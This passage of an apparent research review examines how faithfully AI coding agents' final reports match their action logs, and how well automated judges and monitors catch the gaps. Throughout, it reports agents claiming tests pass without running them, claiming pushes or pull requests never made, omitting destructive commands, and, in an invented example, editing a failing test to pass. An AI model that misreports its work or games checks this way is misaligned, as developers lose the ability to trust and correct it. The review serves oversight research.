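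Merge time is an even weaker measure of whether reviewers noticed a problem. Flagged requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. The average for flagged requests covers only the 115 that maintainers merged, and a few slow ones raise it greatly. The breakdown by agent includes 112 of them and implies an average of about 34 hours. The other three would have to average about five weeks to bring the overall figure to 55.8 hours.

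Gong and colleagues describe the difference as around 40 hours of waste per request, but a request can wait for days without anyone working on it. Flagged requests received fewer reviews than the others (0.42 on average, compared with 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37, compared with 0.64). If mismatched descriptions made reviewers work harder, the numbers for flagged requests would probably be higher.

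Acceptance is just as hard to interpret. Among 364 merged requests that Peralta and colleagues examined, 79.1% had no visible cycle of feedback and revision and no corrections by a reviewer. The reviewers may have checked the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or simply trusted the description. Some of the 115 flagged requests that maintainers merged may contain good code with a careless description, and others may contain a defect that an accurate description would have revealed. To calculate auditing success, a researcher would need to know which changes were faulty, as in experiments that give code reviewers changes with known defects.

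## Coding agents' reports compared with their logs

A coding agent's final message is harder to check than a pull request description because it covers what the agent did as well as what changed in the code. A checker can use the diff to confirm that a test file exists, but needs the log to find out whether the agent ran it.

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-chat (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. A tool from Entire.io records the sessions and saves the transcripts in the developers' public GitHub repositories. The first release, from April 2026, covers 205 repositories, and the September release covers 707, with almost 18,000 sessions. The developers are early adopters who chose to share their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions in the September release come from Entire.io's own repository. If a developer throws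 away all of an agent's work, the transcript never reaches the collection, so some of the worst sessions are missing.

### Four measures and a small example

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed the 5,851 sessions in the first release, which contain 355,942 tool calls (single actions such as reading a file or running a command). They compared each session's log, self-report and plan with one another. The plan is what the agent wrote that it would do, either in its messages or in a task list. A language model split the plans into steps and the reports into claims, and a program sorted the steps, actions and claims into six types: read, write, execute, network, orchestrate (managing task lists and sub-agents) and other.

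In an invented session, an agent plans to read the settings, raise a timeout and run the tests. It then takes six actions.

| Step | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads settings.py | Read |
| 2 | Reads client.py | Read |
| 3 | Raises the timeout in settings.py | Write |
| 4 | Reads errors.log | Read |
| 5 | Turns off the certificate check in client.py | Write |
| 6 | Reads client.py again | Read |

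Its report is "Raised the timeout in settings.py. All tests pass."

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim matches, and each claim can match at most one action. The claim about the timeout matches one action, and the claim about the tests matches none because no test ran. Five of the six logged actions are therefore unmatched, so omission is 5/6, or 0.83.

Recoverability measures how well the simulated reader described earlier, a model that sees only the report, can list the agent's actions. Here the model would list one write and one execution. Only the write is correct, so precision is 1/2. The agent took six actions and the model recovered one of them, so recall is 1/6. The recoverability score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.25.

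Divergence is the share of planned steps that the agent did not carry out in the planned order. The log contains a read followed by a write, but no execution, so one of the three planned steps is missing and divergence is 0.33.

Repair is the share of the report's claims whose types appear in order in the plan, minus the share whose types appear in order in the log. It is positive when the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the log. Here, the report claims a write and an execution. The plan contains both and the log contains only the write, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

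### How much of the log the reports cover

Mean omission was 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Omission is high largely because reports are much shorter than logs. A report with the median four claims can match at most 6.8% of the actions in a log with the median 59, so its omission cannot fall below 0.93. The median omission was 0.949, equivalent to matching three of 59 actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that reports have to be shorter than logs and present the amount of shortening as their finding.

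The matching method also undercounts what a report covers. The claim "Updated the import in twelve files" describes twelve edits but can match only one. Two claims that name the same file can both match the first log entry for that file, and then they count as one.

Another problem is that the log covers the whole session, while the self-report is only the last message. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a median of five user messages per session with Claude Code, the agent used in 82.9% of the omission study's sessions. So the last message may describe only the last request, and the agent may have reported earlier work in earlier messages.

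Mean recoverability was 0.202, and the median was 0.143. Length limits this score too, since a model that correctly lists four of 59 actions and nothing else gets an F1 of only 0.127. The study also had no human readers. The model was told not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, but a programmer who reads that an agent fixed a function will assume that it opened the file first. The score therefore measures how much the reports state explicitly, which may be much less than a developer could infer from them.

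### Omissions that matter to an auditor

If the invented report also mentioned either the certificate check or errors.log, omission would fall from 0.83 to 0.67. An auditor needs to know about the certificate check but not about errors.log. Real logs are full of details that an auditor doesn't need. In the September release of SWE-chat, almost a quarter of all tool calls are to the agents' tools for reading and searching files.

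Omissions are most likely to matter when they involve destructive commands, failed or skipped checks, changes that nobody requested or unfinished work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that are hard or impossible to undo, such as forced pushes and recursive deletes, but did not measure how many the reports mentioned. These commands make up 0.3% of all actions, so the average omission rate would be almost the same whether the reports mentioned all of them or none.

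A more useful measure would count specific omissions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares agents' final messages with their command logs and counts runs in which the agent executes a destructive command without mentioning it, claims that the tests pass without running any, or edits files and then writes almost nothing about it. These counts do not rise merely because the log is long and the report is short.

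### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, divergence averaged 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. The median repair score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But repair scores rose with divergence (Spearman correlation 0.55). Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it.

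Part of this correlation may come from how repair is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, any claims that match the plan also match the log, so repair cannot be above zero. Each planned step missing from the log allows a higher score. Repair could therefore rise with divergence even if agents had no tendency to write reports that follow their plans. Controlling for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's result, but it does not remove this limit on repair. A better control would pair each plan and log with a report from another session and measure how much of the correlation remains.

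The action types are also coarse. An agent that plans to run the tests but deletes a folder instead can have a divergence of zero, because both actions count as "execute."

### Claims that the log does not support

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked individual claims by hand. Their examples include the following.

| Claim in the report | Actions in the log | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Reads and text searches of test files, but no test run | No |
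| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no push | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Inspection of an automated build and its settings, but no command to create a pull request | No |
| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Yes |

A reviewer could catch each of the three unsupported claims by searching the log for one command. These examples do not show how often agents skip the tests, and some agents run them reliably. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a controlled comparison of four coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps. The study still confirmed 13 exaggerated claims across the four agents, including two where the agent said the work was complete but the code passed none of the hidden tests.

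*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common false or unsupported claims are in agents' reports on real work. The researchers randomly selected 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each where possible. One person compared the reports with the conversation and the log, and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports about work, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not fully support. Baumann and colleagues cite a much lower figure from the research organization Transluce, which found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Both figures can be right, because overselling is a narrower category than making any unsupported claim.

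Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done." The pull request used a different branch, so it had not changed. In another, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy," but the health check had tested the previous version. The logs would show that the push and the health check took place, so a reviewer would have to check which branch or version was involved to find the error. The 339 claims include only errors that users noticed, so less visible kinds are probably underrepresented.

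Coding agents' reports may be more reliable when the agents admit problems. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found nine reports that conflicted with the records, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the task. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. With only 21 such reports, the true rate of conflict among them could still be as high as 13%. Even so, a reviewer with limited time has reason to check unqualified claims of success first.

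### An automated judge that failed validation

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had planned to measure how many claims were unsupported across the whole collection. Simple rules could match a claim to the log if the claim named a file or command. They used an automated judge, which they call the adjudicator, for most of the rest, about 53% of all claims. To test it, they hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without looking at its verdicts.

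| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Hand-coded: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The judge agreed with the hand coding on 29 + 26 = 55 claims, or 0.56. It called 66 of the 99 claims supported, while the hand coding found support for 36, so the agreement expected by chance is

(66/99 × 36/99) + (33/99 × 63/99) = 0.45.

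Kappa is (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185, which is very low. Rejecting every claim would have given higher raw agreement, 63 of 99.

The judge's errors mostly favored the agent. It caught only 26 of the 63 unsupported claims (41%), and more than half of the claims it accepted were unsupported. A developer who used it to screen reports would have been falsely reassured about 37 of these 99 claims.

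Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore drew no conclusions from the judge's overall finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. They call this figure a lower bound because the judge was so lenient. The Rogan–Gladen formula would not reliably correct it, because the sum of the judge's recall and specificity, 1.22, is too close to 1 and both rates come from a sample balanced across the judge's verdicts. The hand-coded rate, 63 of 99, does not estimate the rate for the whole collection either, because that sample was not a simple random one and excluded claims that the rules had settled. Unsupported claims are also not necessarily false. For example, a claim to have modified 39 files counted as unsupported if the log did not establish the number.

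The researchers kept the omission results, even though these depend on some of the judge's matches. They argue that a lenient judge can only make reports seem to cover more actions, so true omission would be higher. This is correct for leniency, but limiting each claim to one action and using only the last message both raise measured omission. A language model also extracted the plan steps, and a separate check of this extraction gave an F1 of 0.814, above the threshold of 0.75 set in advance.

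Although this judge failed, a newer language-model detector from Yang and colleagues caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91% of its flags were correct. The detector reads the report along with the earlier conversation and log.

### Later corrections and complaints

SWE-chat records whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code, which might show whether the measures predict problems. Divergence did not predict these corrections (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35), although a moderate effect in either direction is still possible. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in corrected sessions after controlling for length and the number of claims, or about one action in a log of 59.

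These results are weak evidence about whether auditing succeeded, because a developer may rewrite correct code to suit a different design or keep faulty code without noticing the fault. The data also do not show whether the developer read the report.

Complaints are more direct evidence that someone noticed a problem. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work. Experts reviewed 200 of these episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. In 22.6% of the episodes, the agent reported its own work inaccurately, typically by claiming success too early.

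Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall rate of problems fell. The growth was not statistically significant within code editors or within command-line tools when Tang and colleagues analyzed the two separately. Some of the growth could be due to a shift in the data toward command-line sessions, where inaccurate reports were more common (26.7% of episodes, compared with 20.4% in editors).

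Developers probably leave many false claims unchallenged. To find the withdrawn claims described above, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of the inaccurate self-reports that Tang and colleagues had identified, about one for every five SWE-chat sessions. Yet 37% of the reports in their random sample had an unfaithful claim, even though the sample included only one report per session. Developers may have found some of the unchallenged claims too trivial to mention, and may have fixed others without telling the agent.

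Some users discovered the problem by running the software. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed some missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent then found that its new routine was discarding every database command. In another session, the user questioned the report itself, because the agent had added four items to a list of six and reported that the total had risen to 14. After a user objected, dealing with the problem took a median of three more user messages and a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity, which excludes the time users spent reading or testing.

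### How developers check agents' work

Interviews help explain why false reports can go unnoticed. The 17 developers who spoke to Dhanorkar and colleagues in mid-2025 rarely watched their agents work, and those who looked at logs or reasoning usually just skimmed them. Five treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done. One reported looking at the plan and not caring what happens in between.

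This habit is risky if reports tend to describe plans that the agent abandoned. A developer who compares the report with the plan will find that they agree, and may not discover that the agent did something else. In the invented session above, the plan included running the tests and the agent reported that they passed, so the developer could learn only from the log that no test ran.

Several developers also relied on passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One asked the agent to run the tests and show the results, because reviewing results is easier than reading the code. This is safer than accepting the agent's claim that all tests pass, provided the results come from the test program rather than the agent's summary. The developers recognized that this depends on the quality of the tests, and one argued that people should take full responsibility for reviewing them.

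Developers had less to rely on when they worked with unfamiliar tools. One released a feature written in Go after about a month of experience with the language, and said that every line "looked legit." Another gave the same task to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, although both agents could make the same mistake.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the 17 used agents heavily. The developers also tended to assign small tasks, which made it easier to skip the log and check only the result. People who delegate longer tasks may behave differently.

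Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use Cline, a coding agent, to write a script that copied data between Excel files. The engineers paid most attention while the agent was planning. Once it started working, two looked away from the screen, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. They judged the work mainly by whether the Excel file looked right. One engineer noticed inconsistencies in the file and had the agent correct them.

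Afterwards, without access to the code, none of the four participants could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what its first function did. This is evidence of shallow reading, but an engineer can find a serious fault without remembering the number of functions. The study had only four participants and no planted errors, so it cannot show how many errors they would have missed.

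## Automated judges and simulated readers tested against known answers

The one automated judge of agents' reports described in detail so far agreed with people only slightly more than would be expected by chance (kappa 0.185). To test whether other judges do better, researchers need cases with known answers. They can ask experts, plant errors, wait for users to complain or rerun the agent, but each method misses different kinds of errors.

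### Splitting a report into claims

A judge that reads a long report and a long log at once can easily overlook one bad entry. The usual alternative is to split the report into claims, retrieve the log entries relevant to each claim, decide whether they support it, and combine the verdicts into a score.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to delete the duplicate rows from a customer file and run the tests.

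| Entry | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts the rows | 1,000 rows |
| 2 | Deletes duplicate rows | 40 rows deleted |
| 3 | Deletes rows without a phone number | 60 rows deleted |
| 4 | Runs the tests | 12 pass, 1 fails |
| 5 | Edits the failing test | File saved |
| 6 | Runs the tests | 13 pass |

The agent reports, "Removed only the 40 duplicate rows. All 13 tests pass." The report contains three claims: the agent removed 40 duplicates, it removed nothing else, and all the tests pass. Entry 3 shows that the second claim is false.

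The judge can go wrong at every stage. If it shortens the first sentence to "removed 40 duplicate rows" when splitting the report, the false claim disappears. If it retrieves only entry 2, it will find nothing wrong with the deletions, and if it retrieves entry 4 instead of entry 6, it will reject a true claim about the tests. Even if it retrieves entry 3, it may treat rows without a phone number as duplicates. If it gets all three verdicts right but averages them, the report scores 67%, which looks tolerable even though the agent deleted 60 customers.

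If the agent leaves out the word "only," every claim is true and the report gets a perfect score. No claim leads the judge to entry 3, or to entry 5, where the agent changed a test it could not pass. As with pull request descriptions, a judge can find omissions only by starting from the task or the log.

### Checking evidence at its source

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge, Sauron, that uses a rubric, a list of criteria that good work on the task should meet. Sauron searches the log and the final state of the files with small queries. It proposes claims about what it found and gives the location of the evidence for each. A separate check retrieves the evidence from that location again. A program checks claims about exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage judges the other claims. Sauron can base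 a verdict only on claims that pass this check, and it marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget before deciding.

In one case, an agent told the user only that it had updated a spending report. The saved report listed $1,147 in Amazon purchases, but the account data in the log added up to $1,832.48. A judge that saw only the agent's message could not have detected the discrepancy.

The main test used 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent and 2,586 criteria that people had labeled, about 30% of them as unmet. The table gives F1 for finding the unmet criteria when all the judges ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Process criteria concern what the agent did during a run, such as which account it consulted.

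| Judge | Evidence besides the agent's message | F1, all criteria | F1, process criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and log | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and log | 0.52 | 0.82 |

A judge that called every criterion unmet would score about 0.46, so Autorubric's 0.65 is poor. It used the same rubric as the others, which suggests that a rubric does little good without the evidence. Access to the log isn't sufficient either, because Agent-as-a-Judge had it and did worst. (It was designed for code-generation tasks, which may explain some of this.)

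Sanayei and colleagues also planted faults in 637 runs and paired each with a clean version. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and flagged 2% of the clean runs. If 20 of every 1,000 runs were faulty and these rates held, about half its flags would be correct, far better than the commit-message judges described earlier. But real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones, and someone has to write the rubric. In the invented example, a criterion that the file should end up with 960 rows would expose the extra deletions, but only if the rubric's author thought to include it.

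### Benchmarks from 2025

Who&When, an early benchmark for judges of agent logs, collected failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in the first results, the best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

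Scores have risen since. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) puts the best published step accuracy at 52% on logs from automatically generated systems and 28% on logs from hand-built ones. The paper also gives the accuracy of rules that don't read the log. Always naming the first step is right 16% of the time on the first set of logs, and always naming the last step is right 12% of the time on the second. The best systems beat these rules but still miss the labeled step in most of the hand-built cases.

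*TRAIL* (2025) has annotations for every error in a log, not only the decisive one. Its 148 logs contain 841 errors and come from agents answering research questions (the GAIA tasks) or fixing software (SWE-bench). Each log consists of spans, which are single actions such as a model call or a tool call. Localization is the share of the spans flagged by the judge that annotators also marked. The joint score also requires the judge to identify the right type of error. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) list the original scores next to those of newer models.

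| Judge | Localization, GAIA | Localization, SWE-bench | Joint, GAIA | Joint, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), whole log | 0.546 | 0.238 | 0.183 | 0.050 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026), whole log | 0.292 | 0.070 | 0.146 | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026), span by span | 0.823 | 0.860 | 0.616 | 0.638 |

The newer model was better at naming the types of error in a log but worse at locating them, even though its scores exclude the logs that were too long for it (6% of GAIA logs and 23% of SWE-bench logs). Judging each span separately made a large difference. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the method limits performance, not the model.

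I would discount the size of this gain somewhat.

Deepchecks, the company that ran the test, owns the framework. Papers on TRAIL define the score differently. Sanayei and colleagues, whose judge also beat TRAIL's own, score a judge by the share of annotated spans it finds. A judge that flags only one obvious error per log can do well under Madvil and colleagues' definition but badly under Sanayei and colleagues'.

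*AgentRewardBench* (2025) tests whether automated judges can tell if an agent's run succeeded. Experts reviewed over 1,300 logs of agents using websites and labeled each one for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition. The benchmark compared the verdicts of 12 judges with these labels. The fixed rules that many web benchmarks use to score agents rejected many runs that the experts considered valid, so an automatic rule is not always a safe source of known answers.

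### When the labeled step is a convention

Any score based on expert labels can mislead if the labels are easy to guess. Naagarajan and Streif built a test from simulated airline and retail customer service, where most failing agents give up. The label for such a run marks where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. On three of their sets of logs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, better than every method they tested.

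They also used replay to check whether each failed run had a decisive step, meaning an action after which the correct steps could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one. In the others, the agent could still have succeeded when it stopped, so which step counts as "decisive" depends on how the term is defined. TRAIL has a related problem, since 81% of its logs contain more than one annotated error.

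A judge can therefore score low because it defines the decisive step differently. When Naagarajan and Streif told one model that giving up counts as the decisive step, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another, but it still did worse than the last-step rule.

*RecordRoute* (2026) shows the same issue in a trained system. Its error locator found the exact step in 82% of logs from task collections not seen in training. On logs from unfamiliar agent software, it was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 49.4% for the last-step rule.

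Labels are more reliable when the errors are inserted deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro inserts an error into successful runs and keeps only those that then fail, which yields 12,326 failed logs with a known cause. But inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) instead uses natural failures in which people have verified the first mistake. These mistakes occur at varied positions, so always guessing the same position doesn't work.

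### AgentMonBench

The benchmarks described so far test whether a judge can recognize failures or locate errors. A reviewer also needs to know about choices the agent made without asking, even if the program runs and the tests pass. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether a model can find such choices and has three parts with 100 examples each.

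To build SpecGAP, the researchers take a detailed task document and the finished program, then delete four or five conditions from the document, such as how to score unanswered questions. The model under test, called the monitor, has to find behavior in the program that the document no longer specifies. SpecGAP contains 484 deleted conditions.

SilentSwap keeps the document and changes the program. Each example contains five substitutions, such as scoring answers by similar meaning where the document requires an exact match. The program's existing tests must pass before and after each substitution. A new test, written for that substitution, must pass on the original program and fail on the altered one. The researchers repeat the new test with the other four substitutions present to make sure none of them causes the failure.

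Each FeedbackTrace case is the log of a real SWE-chat session, cut just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to identify the decision that most needs the user's confirmation. In one example, the agent's cleanup deleted saved data that the user wanted to keep.

The labels support different conclusions. A silent substitution is certain to exist and to change the program's behavior, but a model wrote it, and the monitor is told that there are exactly five. A deleted requirement is certain to be missing, but a monitor gets no credit for finding another real gap in the document. A user's objection shows that a real person cared about the decision, but the absence of an objection shows much less, because developers leave many false claims unchallenged.

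Eight models working from the raw material had F1 scores of 0.12 to 0.49 for finding the deleted requirements. On FeedbackTrace, they scored 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1 for matching the decision behind the objection. These scores may underestimate the models' ability, because the models ran with reasoning switched off or set low.

Sun and colleagues also tested a remedy, a program that uses no model. It groups log entries by the request they serve and links each request to the actions and replies that followed. For code, it groups conditions with the operations and results that depend on them. To measure false alarms, they gave three models 50 sessions with a decision worth disclosing and 50 without.

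| Model | Caught, raw log | False alarms, raw log | Caught, grouped log | False alarms, grouped log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly everything, so its 90% is almost meaningless. Grouping the logs helped all three models, but the sizes of the gains are uncertain because each figure is based on 50 sessions. Even the best setup would be hard for users to tolerate. If one session in ten needed the user's attention, GLM-5.3 with grouped logs would raise 54 useful alerts and 144 needless ones per 1,000 sessions.

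Better retrieval alone won't fix these failures. Sun and colleagues examined the cases where monitors with grouped logs failed on FeedbackTrace, of which there were between 55 and 66 per model, depending on the judge. The relevant log entries were in view in every case. For the deleted requirements, the monitor had also seen the evidence in about three quarters or more of the failures.

### Rerunning the agent to test a diagnosis

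Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels altogether. Their agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock for a simulated online shop, where a program can check the final result exactly and restore any earlier state. The test works as follows:

1. A model reads the log of a failed run, knowing that it failed but not why. It names one step and one action to put in its place.
2. A program restores the shop to its state just before that step and carries out the new action. The original agent then continues on its own. This happens five times.
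3. The program does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo.
4. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one.

If the agent succeeds in four of five reruns with the new action and one of five with the old, causal repair is 60 percentage points. The placebo reruns, which keep the old action, are needed because agents sometimes recover on a second try. When the program restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded.

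Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Average repair ranged from 32 to 51 points, with Grok 4.7 highest, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

One case shows why replay and labels can give different results. An agent had failed to send a customer an adequate email about compensation. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five reruns. Two models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five reruns, compared with none for the placebo. If the label named step 43, step 34 would be marked wrong, even though the change there often led the agent to succeed.

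Canale and Soulis also scored each model by how often it chose the step that most other models chose. The ranking by this score had a correlation of only 0.43 with the ranking by repair. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the consensus most often, on 87% of failures, but ranked eighth in repair. The consensus is among models, so the result does not directly show how expert labels would compare.

Replay shows that an action would have rescued the run, which doesn't quite establish the cause. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can work. A failure with two independent causes may look impossible to diagnose, because the test allows only one change. The score also doesn't depend on the model's written diagnosis, so a model can get full credit for the right action even if its explanation is false.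 The method needs an environment that a program can restore, which rules out most real work involving other people.

Models that diagnose failures well afterward do not always prevent them. In a second test, five models watched runs as they happened, without knowing how they would end, and could replace one irreversible action. Four of these models had also taken the first test, and for three of them the two results did not differ detectably. The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, fell from 45 points to 31 on the same 62 failures. This seems to be partly because it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, after which the agent could repeat its mistake.

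### How large the judges' biases are

The judges of commit messages and self-reports described earlier were too lenient, but a judge can also be too harsh. Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether customer-service runs had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. About 90% were failures, so a simple count of correct verdicts would make the model look accurate. However, its confidence ranked failed runs above successful ones no better than chance. Success depended on the shop's or airline's database, and successful and failed conversations could end equally politely. In Canale and Soulis's live test, by contrast, the five models interrupted between 1 and 8 of 25 runs that were going to succeed. For each judge and task, an evaluator has to measure both how often the judge passes failed runs and how often it fails successful ones.

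Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor text from itself or similar models. AgentMonBench allows a rough check, because GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max both scored the same answers, including those of GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.2 favored its relative, GLM-5.3 would gain more than other models from having GLM-5.2 as the judge. When the models used raw material, this extra gain was at most 0.01 on five of the six judge-assigned scores. On the sixth, for locating silent substitutions, GLM-5.2 gave GLM-5.3 a score 0.27 higher than Qwen3.7-Max did, compared with an average of 0.14 higher for the other seven models. This excess could be self-preference, but it disappeared when the models used grouped evidence.

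Length has a clearer effect. For three models reading raw logs in FeedbackTrace, the share of answers that cited a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of logs to 42% for the longest third, where the typical log was about nine times as long. Longer logs may also be harder for other reasons. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier work in which the length and order of the responses being judged swayed the judges.

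Rewording a prompt may matter less than changing a definition in it. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same instructions in different words and order, its repair score fell from 37 to 31 points. Running the original prompt again gave 34, so the change was within ordinary variation. Changing the definition had a larger effect, as the jump from 41% to 85% on the giving-up cases shows. AgentMonBench's judges have different instructions for different parts of the benchmark. For omitted requirements, they should give half credit when unsure between half and none, but they should judge silent substitutions "adversarially," so scores on the two parts are not comparable.

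### Votes, reasoning and human review

Asking the same model many times is a weak remedy. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) ran one model 40 times on each log and took a majority vote on which step was critical. The vote identified the correct step 29.6% of the time. A structured method that used the same model and slightly less text did better.

Agreement between different models is more informative. In ReplayRCA, diagnoses that matched the step most other models chose had an average repair of 48 points, compared with 31 for the rest. Some of this difference may be because models agree more on easy failures.

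When Canale and Soulis raised Claude Haiku 5.5's reasoning effort from high to maximum, the model gained 15 points of repair and used about twelve times as much reasoning text. Raising GPT-6.1 Sol's effort from medium to maximum made no significant difference.

Building the tests still requires human review. Models drafted the FeedbackTrace labels, and reviewers changed the supporting evidence in 36 of 100 cases and the rating of how serious the decision was in 25. When two people reviewed the labels independently, they agreed on 93. Evaluators can also use such labels to correct a judge's overall rates with the statistical methods described earlier.

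### Models that stand in for readers

Because a simulated reader makes predictions that the evaluator can check, instead of rating the explanation, a convincing style earns no credit by itself.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this idea to models' explanations of their own answers. In a typical question, a model reads a short patient profile, predicts whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The simulated reader then sees a second profile that differs in one or two features, such as age, and predicts the model's answer to it, once without the explanation and once with it.

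Hase and colleagues had introduced this kind of before-and-after comparison in 2020. A 2024 method for language models measured only accuracy with the explanation, which can be high simply because the answers are easy to guess. Mayne and colleagues also divide by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A value of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanations mislead.

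The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics, with five smaller models as simulated readers. Explanations improved the readers' accuracy for every model, by 4 to 11 percentage points (normalized gains of 11% to 37%). Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary ones.

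Some results differed widely from the averages. The gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, and some combinations of model and dataset showed no gain or a loss. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated principle was not to take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

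Explanations like that one, after which all five simulated readers predicted wrongly, made up about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The readers' errors are therefore not independent. If they were, and each reader were wrong 30% of the time, all five would be wrong together only about 0.2% of the time.

Mayne and colleagues then tested whether a model's explanations contained information about its decisions that other models lacked. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalized gain, which is good evidence that they did contain such information. But the substitutes still delivered 88% to 95% of the gain. Most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply without access to the model it was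 explaining, so a high gain is not strong evidence that an explanation reports the model's own reasoning.

The results also concern yes-or-no answers about short profiles. Mayne and colleagues regard free text as an open problem, and a code change or a long log differs even more from what they tested.

Like a person, a simulated reader must combine the explanation with background knowledge. But that knowledge may be quite different from a person's, and the simulated reader gives every word the same attention, which the developers in the interviews did not. It has also probably learned from much of the same text as the model it is predicting, so it may predict that model's behavior better than a person could. Its instructions can also make it read differently from a person. The simulated reader that reconstructed agents' actions from their reports was told not to fill in obvious steps, which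 a programmer would have filled in.

The choice of model can also change the result. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the small open models used as readers predicted that an answer would change more often than the other readers did. In Naagarajan and Streif's airline and retail conversations, a model played the customer. When they replaced GPT-4o with another model in that role, the AUC of a detector that relied on the text of the conversation fell from 0.81 to 0.55, close to chance. All the readers in Mayne and colleagues' study were models, so its gains may not hold for people, whose predictions researchers have to measure directly.

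## Automatic scores and human performance in experiments on single predictions

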